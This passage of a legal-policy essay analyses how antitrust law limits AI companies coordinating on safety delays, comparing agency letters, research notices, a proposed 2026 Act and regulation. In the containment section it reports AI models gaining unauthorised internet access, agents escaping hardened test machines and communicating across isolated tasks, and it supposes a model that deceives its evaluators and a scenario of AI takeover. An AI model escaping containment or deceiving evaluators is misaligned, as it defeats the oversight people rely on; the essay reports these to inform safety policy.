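In the example, the companies would fail to coordinate even if they could talk. Askell and colleagues' rule for when a company should cooperate weighs each outcome by how likely the company thinks its rival is to cooperate. When a disaster costs each laboratory $50 billion, Alder gains $3 billion by launching whether Birch waits or launches, so it launches even if it trusts Birch completely. Talking can build trust, but Alder would keep its word only if breaking it carried a penalty of more than $3 billion, and American courts would be unlikely to enforce a private contract that imposed one.

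Trust matters much more if launching alone is less profitable. Suppose nervous customers and bad publicity cut the earnings of a lone launch from $8 billion to $4 billion. After subtracting the risk, Alder would get 0 by launching while Birch waited, and 1 by waiting too. It now wants to wait if Birch will, but would still lose 3 by waiting alone. By the rule, Alder should wait if it is more than 75 per cent sure that Birch will (at 75 per cent, three chances of gaining 1 balance one chance of losing 3). One telephone call might make both companies sure enough, but their lawyers would forbid it. The exclusions do the most damage in situations like this, where both companies would keep a promise to wait but are not allowed to make one.

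Laboratories that face the same choice repeatedly may not need the call. With the original earnings, a laboratory that always waits gets 1 each time, while one that cheats gets 4 once and then 0, because its rival never waits again. Waiting is better if the laboratories expect more than four rounds in all. They could settle into this pattern by watching each other's launches, although a plaintiff might call a long run of matching delays an unspoken agreement.

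Askell and colleagues think repeated choices generally make cooperation easier, and that their single-round example is therefore too pessimistic. They add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. The employees' July statement describes this situation, in which AI systems may soon take over AI research. A company that expected one decisive round would have little reason to protect its reputation for the future. Rivals can also see each other's launches but not their training runs, so they could match a release delay far more easily than a research slowdown.

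The evidence from distillation and the joint tests suggests that legal caution discourages companies from cooperating but doesn't prevent it. The law is a bigger obstacle to joint delays, because a lawyer who advises against them is probably right. Removing that obstacle would help companies in the telephone-call situation, but not companies that would break a promise to delay or that prefer to launch together.

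### Whether safety is cover for a cartel

Critics suspect that the companies want to slow down because it would be profitable. Suppose each laboratory in the example would earn $6 billion, not $4 billion, if both waited, because subscribers would keep paying for the old models and neither laboratory would have to buy as much computing power. Both would then want an agreement to wait even if waiting did nothing for safety. They would still describe the agreement as a safety measure, and might sincerely believe it was one.

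Hanley and Rao dismiss the industry's request for an exemption as a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 says the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had publicly asked only for a narrow waiver for conversations.

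Safety talks can favour the largest companies even if nobody intends it. If the leaders agree that every new model should go through tests that cost $20 million, testing one model would take 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half for a start-up that earns $40 million. The leaders' engineers would also write tests that suited their own models, because those are the models they know. Cloud companies and large customers might then insist on the tests, which would make a voluntary standard hard to avoid.

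The stronger the catch-up objection is, the weaker the cartel objection becomes, because companies that pause while outsiders overtake them are unlikely to profit from the delay for long. To keep profiting, they would have to hold the outsiders back too, and a delay that bound everyone would also be the most useful for safety. The agreement that looked most suspicious to an antitrust enforcer would therefore often be the one that reduced the risk most. An enforcer could learn something about the companies' motives from whether they accept terms that a cartel would dislike, such as an early end date or lower subscription prices during the delay.

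None of this shows what the chief executives want. Amodei's public case for slowing down included embedded evaluators, which add to his company's costs without restricting anyone else. But it makes sense for antitrust law not to depend on motives, since a judge cannot easily check them and they can change after the agreement is in place.

### Whether governments should set the limits

Even a sincere agreement would let a handful of companies decide how much risk everyone else runs and how long buyers wait. People who object to this would have governments set the limits. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They argue that arrangements below the state level are not enough when the reward for harmful conduct outweighs the disapproval it attracts, as they expect it will with AI.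 They are more hopeful about nationally enforced standards for deployment.

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a slowdown with almost no preparation, and sets out four ways to do it:

- The government orders a temporary pause in improving frontier models. It could enforce this by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies must use at least, for example, 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
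- Companies may only use models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company must stay below a limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe a month.

Requiring companies to publish their safety research discourages cheating. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. But a company that passed off capability research as safety research would have to publish the results, so it would be paying for work that benefits its rivals.

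The proposal illustrates its risk limit with a scenario in which AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers this to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. A limit of 1 per cent a month is much less strict than it sounds, because if three companies each ran that risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. The scenario's numbers are guesses that show how the scheme would work, but a fall of 35 percentage points is far more than anyone has credited to a safety body.

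None of the four needs Alder and Birch to promise each other anything, so antitrust law wouldn't block them, and the companies may lobby for them together. In that sense the exclusions remove only a weaker substitute for regulation. But that substitute may be the only option available, since Congress may act too late for a company that expects a dangerous model within a year. Governments can also get the limits wrong or use them to punish a company they dislike. AI Futures Project admits that its risk limit is especially open to such abuse because it depends so much on the assessors' judgement. A rule about computing power is cruder, but it treats the leading companies alike.

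### What testing, security and incident work can do instead

Whether the exclusions remove the most important coordination also depends on the value of the permitted work, which can make a safeguard cheap enough for each laboratory to adopt without an agreement. Suppose Alder and Birch develop a safeguard together that costs each of them $50 million to run and cuts the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point for each laboratory that uses it. Even if a disaster would cost Alder only $10 billion, the safeguard saves it $100 million on average, so Alder adopts it without any promise from Birch. If both adopt it, they get half the safety benefit they would get if both waited, and customers get the new models on time.

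Something similar is possible with containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment. Axios reported that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests, after someone accidentally connected them to the internet. OpenAI later set its strongest models to attack its own test environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep programs isolated), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. Another laboratory can check for the same holes the day it reads this, without knowing when OpenAI will launch its next model. For the failures that happened in 2026, sharing such details quickly was probably more useful than a joint delay would have been.

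Askell and colleagues recommended this sort of work in 2019, including joint research on verifying AI systems, common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research and joint defences against misuse. They said it had to comply with antitrust law, and cited the federal guidelines on collaboration that the agencies have since withdrawn. They saw value in it beyond the results, since engineers who work together learn what their rivals worry about and have more reason to trust them.

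Permitted work helps much less with a danger that nobody knows how to fix. A test might reveal that a model deceives its evaluators whenever it expects to get away with it. If researchers needed a year to find a remedy, Alder and Birch would still have to choose between waiting and launching after sharing the result. The result might frighten one of them into waiting alone. Otherwise, only a joint delay or a law would give researchers that year, and an agreement among American companies could give them perhaps four to six months before others caught up.

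The claim that the exclusions remove the most important coordination is therefore strongest in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the danger has no easy remedy, a delay of a few months would make a real difference, and the companies would honor an agreement if they were allowed to make one. Antitrust law does obstruct such agreements. For most misuse and containment problems, the companies can already do the more valuable work. For a slowdown of a year or more, they need governments whether or not antitrust law lets them talk.

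The nuclear industry offers some evidence on how to make permitted work more effective. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and helps operators share what they learn. Askell and colleagues compare it with Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme in the chemical industry that most observers consider less successful. They suggest the Institute may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

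## Legal ways to put the excluded subjects back on the agenda

Companies that want to discuss a risky subject can already ask the Justice Department for a business review first. They describe the planned arrangement, and the Department replies with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000, the Department sent the Electric Power Research Institute such a letter about cyber threats. ProMarket recommends the procedure for groups like Project Glasswing, and notes that most requests concern joint ventures or the sharing of business information, so a request from AI companies would not be unusual.

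A favourable letter does not bind the FTC, the states or customers, and the Justice Department can still change its mind. The Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, early in 2026, but a group of states carried on without it. Semafor reported in April that a federal jury had found against the company. Private plaintiffs can also go ahead without an agency, as the subscribers did in the lawsuit over the alleged slowdown that Scripps News reported.

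The FTC offers advisory opinions. If the commissioners issue one, the FTC will not act against a company that discloses all the facts, relies on the opinion in good faith, and stops promptly if the FTC withdraws it. A staff opinion is weaker because it does not bind the commissioners. Both agencies consider only proposed conduct, so companies cannot use these procedures to clear something they have already begun.

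Just Security says both procedures "often take months", which is too slow to help with a flaw an engineer has just found. The government can make them much faster when it wants to. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed, and in early April the Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical-supply distributors. But the distributors had promised not to use the arrangement to raise prices or reduce output, and AI companies could not make that promise for a joint delay.

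Either agency could plausibly clear cross-testing of unreleased models, or a scheme for matching suspicious accounts through an independent body. Either could in theory clear a joint delay, but it would have to promise not to challenge something courts ordinarily condemn per se. The Justice Department also normally publishes requests along with its replies, so a company that asked about a delay and was refused would have given future plaintiffs a description of the plan.

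### Notification of joint research

Companies do not need an official's approval to use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), the statute under which MLCommons files its notices. They file a notice within 90 days of signing a written agreement, and the government then publishes their names and the venture's general purpose. The statute's limit on damages, which also covers similar claims under state law, would cut the $120 million award in the earlier subscriber example to $40 million. Courts must also judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, whether or not the companies have filed.

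Felstead points out that the statute's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Tests of a rival's unreleased model could well qualify. Just Security objects that researchers often need to talk before anyone can draw up a formal contract, so notification will generally be unavailable. This is true of a first call between strangers but seems less true of companies that already work together. The Frontier Model Forum's members have signed one information-sharing agreement, and a standing research agreement could cover many later conversations.

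Notification does not help with release dates, a halt in development or prices, because the statute excludes these subjects. Felstead suggests Congress could amend the statute to allow output restrictions that companies can show reduce a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability. He would require the process to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

### The agencies' inquiry and the comments on AI safety

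On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into guidance to replace the withdrawn collaboration guidelines. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the previous administration had withdrawn them "entirely out of spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said collaborations that help competition were "not only permissible but also encouraged". The agencies asked about joint licensing, conditional dealing with competitors, pricing algorithms, data sharing and cooperation over labour. They did not mention AI safety, but several groups raised it.

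Some, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), asked for guidance on AI security. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, proposed that the agencies ordinarily apply the rule of reason to coordination on standards and safety testing, with safe harbours or a presumption of legality where appropriate. The International Center for Law & Economics asked for one safe harbour for sharing information about cyber threats and another for joint research by companies with up to 25 per cent of the market. It also wanted favourable treatment for "open and nondiscriminatory" work on safety standards.

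The market-share limit would probably exclude the leading AI developers, and the openness condition fits public tests better than the Forum's confidential warnings. These proposals all concern information, research or standards. Felstead goes further and suggests that the guidelines explain when the rule of reason could apply to a pausing arrangement. That would be more useful to a company lawyer than another assurance about technical standards, but it would still only be the agencies' opinion, and a judge hearing a subscriber's lawsuit could interpret the engineers' case differently.

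As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines. On 1 July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revisiting the old ones, and Just Security reported in August that they had issued nothing on AI security.

### The six risks in the proposed Act

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914. Like the 2015 cyber Act on which its sponsors modelled it, the bill would exempt certain cooperation from antitrust law. The exemption applies only to work on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for one of six things to happen:

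- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distils, trains or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely and significant effect on security or on public health or safety.
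- AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
- Outsiders can get unauthorised access to AI, and this either creates a substantial risk of one of those dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

The list covers most of the dangers that safety bodies study. It leaves out disinformation and job losses, and it would not normally cover an American start-up that copies a rival's model to sell a cheaper one. A general slowdown of the sort Amodei described might qualify under the item on self-improvement, but only if the companies connected it to a substantial risk of a specific danger, such as losing control of a model.

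### Sharing information and agreeing to delays

The bill has separate clauses for information and for delays. Under the information-sharing clause, companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. Alder could lend Birch two engineers to help install a filter, without telling the government first. Despite the word "exclusive", an insubstantial part of an action may serve other purposes.

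This clause does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The sponsors took the list from the 2015 Act but left out two of its items, customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The omissions look deliberate, because a list of accounts suspected of distillation is a customer list and a launch date is competitive planning. Alder might be able to tell Birch when it plans to launch a model if the date is relevant to the danger.

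The delay clause lets companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Their exclusive purpose must be to reduce covered risks. Before the delay begins, they must give the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

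Under the bill, Alder and Birch could begin a delay as soon as they sent the notice, without the Department's permission. This suits an emergency, but the bill doesn't limit how long a delay can last or require them to renew the notice. Felstead's proposed amendment to the research statute would at least require a time limit and a review.

An earlier, more cautious version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, covered exchanges of information for coordinating strategies on delays but did not expressly mention agreements. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have removed their whole exemption by determining that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Companies could not have relied much on the exemption, because an official's change of mind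 would have exposed them to damages. The July bill is therefore more useful to them, but it gives enforcers less control.

The delay clause seems to cover talks that lead to a notified delay, but it is unclear whether it protects talks that end without one. If Alder and Birch spent a week comparing launch dates, failed to agree on a delay and never wrote to the Department, they might have to argue that the information-sharing clause covered the whole conversation. A cautious lawyer would probably send a draft notice before the first meeting.

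### The burden of proof, confidentiality and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies would raise it after being sued. They would have to show it was more likely than not that they acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. A company that received information or help would also need reasonable internal controls to limit the use of either for other purposes. If Birch's safety staff learned Alder's launch date, for instance, the controls should keep them from passing it to the sales department.

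The bill therefore protects companies less than the word "exemption" suggests. The 2015 Act required courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing cyber threat information in line with the Act. Under the new bill, a judge would often need to see emails and hear witnesses before deciding what a company's purpose was, so the defence may not reassure in-house lawyers much. Still, it seems fair to make the company prove its purpose, because a company that wants to delay its rivals' products is much better placed than a subscriber to explain why.

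The bill's definition of antitrust law includes state antitrust laws as far as they are consistent with federal law, so state attorneys general could not easily avoid the exemption. European competition law would still apply. The bill wouldn't help the defendants in *Buist*, since it has no clause covering past conduct and they could not have given a notice that did not yet exist.

Notices would be confidential. The Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and it would have to refuse public requests for them. This secrecy is reasonable because a notice might describe a model's most dangerous ability and when criminals could expect to get it. But subscribers might never learn that two companies had agreed to hold a product back, and a start-up could not object to a restriction it did not know about. MLCommons's research notices, by contrast, appear in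 the official gazette. Congress could require a short public summary without the technical details, perhaps 90 days after each delay began.

The only official who would have to receive the notices is a political appointee, or someone acting in the job. Semafor reported that Assefi's predecessor, Gail Slater, was ousted after lobbyists in the Live Nation case bypassed the antitrust staff and appealed to their superiors. Whatever happened in that case, it is a reason not to send secret notices to only one office.

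The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a joint action that failed the burden of proof. The court could also stop an action that met the burden if the Attorney General showed that the action was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. If Alder and Birch paused and a Chinese laboratory was about to overtake them, the government could use the catch-up objection to argue that the pause had increased those risks overall. Private plaintiffs could not use this argument to recover damages for conduct that met the exemption's conditions.

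### What limits the delay clause

The ban on price-fixing and boycotts refers only to the information-sharing clause. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists both as remaining illegal but omits that qualification. Defendants could argue that Congress knew how to ban price-fixing and boycotts and chose not to extend that ban to delays.

This argument should probably fail for prices. The delay clause covers agreements that work "via delaying or otherwise limiting" what companies do with AI, and a price is not a limit on release or training. Courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A price term would also be hard to justify under the exclusive-purpose test, and customers could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

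Boycotts are harder, because many sensible delays involve refusing customers. If Alder and Birch release their models only to hospitals and banks for two months, they are jointly refusing everyone else. The delay clause appears to allow this as a limit on release or deployment, and a boycott ban that applied to the clause might forbid a staged release. That may be why the sponsors confined the ban to information sharing. But the delay clause might also cover an agreement to cut off a cloud company that hosts open-weight models, if the participants could present this as a limit on deployment. They would still have to prove that they weren't trying to hurt a competitor.

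Just Security concludes that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". Its writers are from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. That conclusion is too confident as long as the most powerful clause relies mainly on a test of purpose. Congress could improve the bill by adding one sentence clarifying that the delay clause does not permit agreements on price, and another limiting joint refusals to named models and fixed periods.

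### A 60-day delay, with and without a price term

Suppose Alder finds that its next model can break into well-defended company networks without help. It tells Birch under the information-sharing clause, and Birch finds the same ability in its own model. They notify the Justice Department that neither will sell its model to the general public for 60 days, and they identify offensive cyber weapons as the risk. Selected security teams get both models immediately, so they can repair their systems before the public can buy the models.

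Ten million subscribers would each have received $4 a month of extra value from the new models. Over two months they lose $80 million, which a court could treble to $240 million. Under current law, the subscribers could argue that the agreement was an output restriction and therefore per se illegal. The Act would give the companies a good defence, because they could produce the test results, the list of security teams and the agreed end date. But if an email from Birch's finance chief described the delay as a chance to sell more of the old model, a jury might conclude that safety was not the exclusive purpose, and the companies could have to pay the whole amount.

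The Act could also make the promise binding, because courts would no longer have an antitrust reason to refuse to enforce it. If Birch launched on day 30, Alder could probably sue for breach of contract. A large enough penalty in the contract could then remove the incentive to launch first.

Now suppose the companies also agree to charge subscribers $2 a month more for their old models during the delay, to recover lost sales. The surcharge costs subscribers $40 million, which becomes $120 million in damages after trebling. It does not reduce the risk of a cyberattack, so the delay clause should not protect it.

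The surcharge might also remove the protection for the delay. The bill applies the exclusive-purpose test to an "action" but does not specify whether a delay and a surcharge in the same agreement are one action or two. The companies would owe $120 million for the surcharge alone if a court treated them as two, but could owe $360 million if it treated them as one action with a substantial commercial purpose.

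The companies also could not safely agree to freeze prices during the delay to show that they were not exploiting it. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court held that agreements among doctors on maximum fees were per se illegal. Alder and Birch would have to decide separately not to raise their prices.

### Which route reaches which subject

The table compares the routes. "Agency statement" means a business review letter, an FTC advisory opinion or new guidelines, none of which would stop private lawsuits.

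| Excluded subject | Agency statement | NCRPA notice | The proposed Act | A legal duty on every developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Unlikely for a joint delay | No | Yes, for a covered risk and with notice | Yes |
| Deployment | Unlikely for a joint limit | No | Yes, including use inside the company | Yes |
| Pace of development | Unlikely | No | Yes, if tied to a covered risk | Yes |
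| Capability thresholds | Tests and definitions, but probably not a promise to halt | Tests and definitions | Tests, definitions and, with notice, a promise to halt | Yes |
| Prices | No | No | No, though the delay clause should make this explicit | No agreement needed |
| Whom to serve | Warnings and shared checking methods | Research on checking methods | Warnings, and probably joint limits on access to a model | Yes |

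The existing routes are therefore most useful for work that antitrust law already mostly allows. Only the Act or a legal duty would help much with joint delays.

The Act has made little visible progress. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracks legislation that affects science, and its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the Senate bill after its introduction. AIP listed nine cosponsors for the House bill, five Republicans and four Democrats, but no action after introduction there either. Neither bill appears to have advanced since, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

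Supporters have also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. No such exemption appears to have become law.

### How officials and antitrust experts responded

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google, the Future of Life Institute and several trade associations among the Act's supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The sponsors mostly spoke about Chinese theft and shared threat information. In its statement, Google praised clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on benchmarks, and did not mention delays. This emphasis may help the bill politically, but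 members of Congress could support it without noticing that it would legalise a coordinated pause.

The administration is much less keen on pauses, judging by the "moat-digging" reply that Law360 reported in October. The Act is narrower than the exemption the companies asked for, since it requires a notice and a specific danger, but its delay clause would allow part of what they wanted. The administration does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill.

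Assefi sounded more open in April, before the companies' request. He told Semafor that he would consider "creative solutions" and that his division should not be afraid of "nuanced new approaches to a new problem", provided it could still stop unlawful collaboration. Ferguson's doubts about the companies' sincerity, which Law360 reported in September, came after Amodei asked for a waiver. The officials may have become more sceptical over the year, but it seems at least as likely that they always supported clearer rules for ordinary cooperation and never wanted rivals to agree on a slowdown.

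Antitrust experts were nearly as unenthusiastic about an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) gave contributors a choice between relying on existing law and creating an exemption or guidance. The most common answer was guidance without an exemption. Several people mentioned business review letters or FTC opinions, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. At least one accepted an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, because of a "slippery slope".

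The experts distrusted Congress. One expected a statutory exemption to be incoherent, and another worried that new technology would make the exemption's rules obsolete. Agencies can change guidance faster, but this also makes it less dependable, as companies discovered when the agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024. A contributor who favoured business review letters also wished for "more confidence" in today's agencies.

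The survey is informal, and the Chamber did not publish a count of the answers. Its question also combined slowing a rollout with coordinating one, so some contributors may have had shared tests in mind when they said existing law was enough. Guidance could help with shared tests, but the contributors did not explain how it would protect companies from private lawsuits over a joint delay, and nothing in existing law suggests that it could.

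### Supervised talks and a duty to stop

Hanley and Rao reject an exemption and recommend a structure for safety talks that companies could use until the federal government takes the lead. Such talks could move some subjects out of private meetings without giving the companies permission to restrict output. That may be all the companies need for technical subjects such as testing and containment, but the structure would not let Alder and Birch promise each other a delay.

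Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the US government can approve and supervise voluntary agreements among companies when national defence is at risk. An official chairs the meetings where companies develop an agreement, a full transcript is kept, and the antitrust agencies monitor the process. Before an agreement can take effect, the Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive one could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 for the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

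The procedure has a stronger check than the proposed Act because officials approve the agreement before the companies carry it out. But it is slow, and Congress wrote it mainly to help companies produce more, so a plan to hold products back would fit it badly. The statute also mentions "preparedness programs", which a determined administration might stretch to cover a short delay for repairing computer networks, but the current administration has shown no sign of wanting to try.

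A legal duty to stop would avoid most of these difficulties, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution. One of the Chamber's contributors also preferred regulation in advance to an exemption, arguing that the leading developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe by themselves.

Much would depend on what the statute left the companies to decide. Suppose Congress required every developer to halt work at a "critical" level of cyber ability but let the industry define "critical". Alder and Birch would have good reason to choose a definition that their next models did not meet, and they would need to discuss those models to choose it. If a regulator set the level after hearing from each company separately, and decided when work could resume, the companies would have much less to negotiate. They could still share tests and warnings under the existing rules, and a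 start-up would have the same chance as Alder to tell the regulator that the level was wrong.
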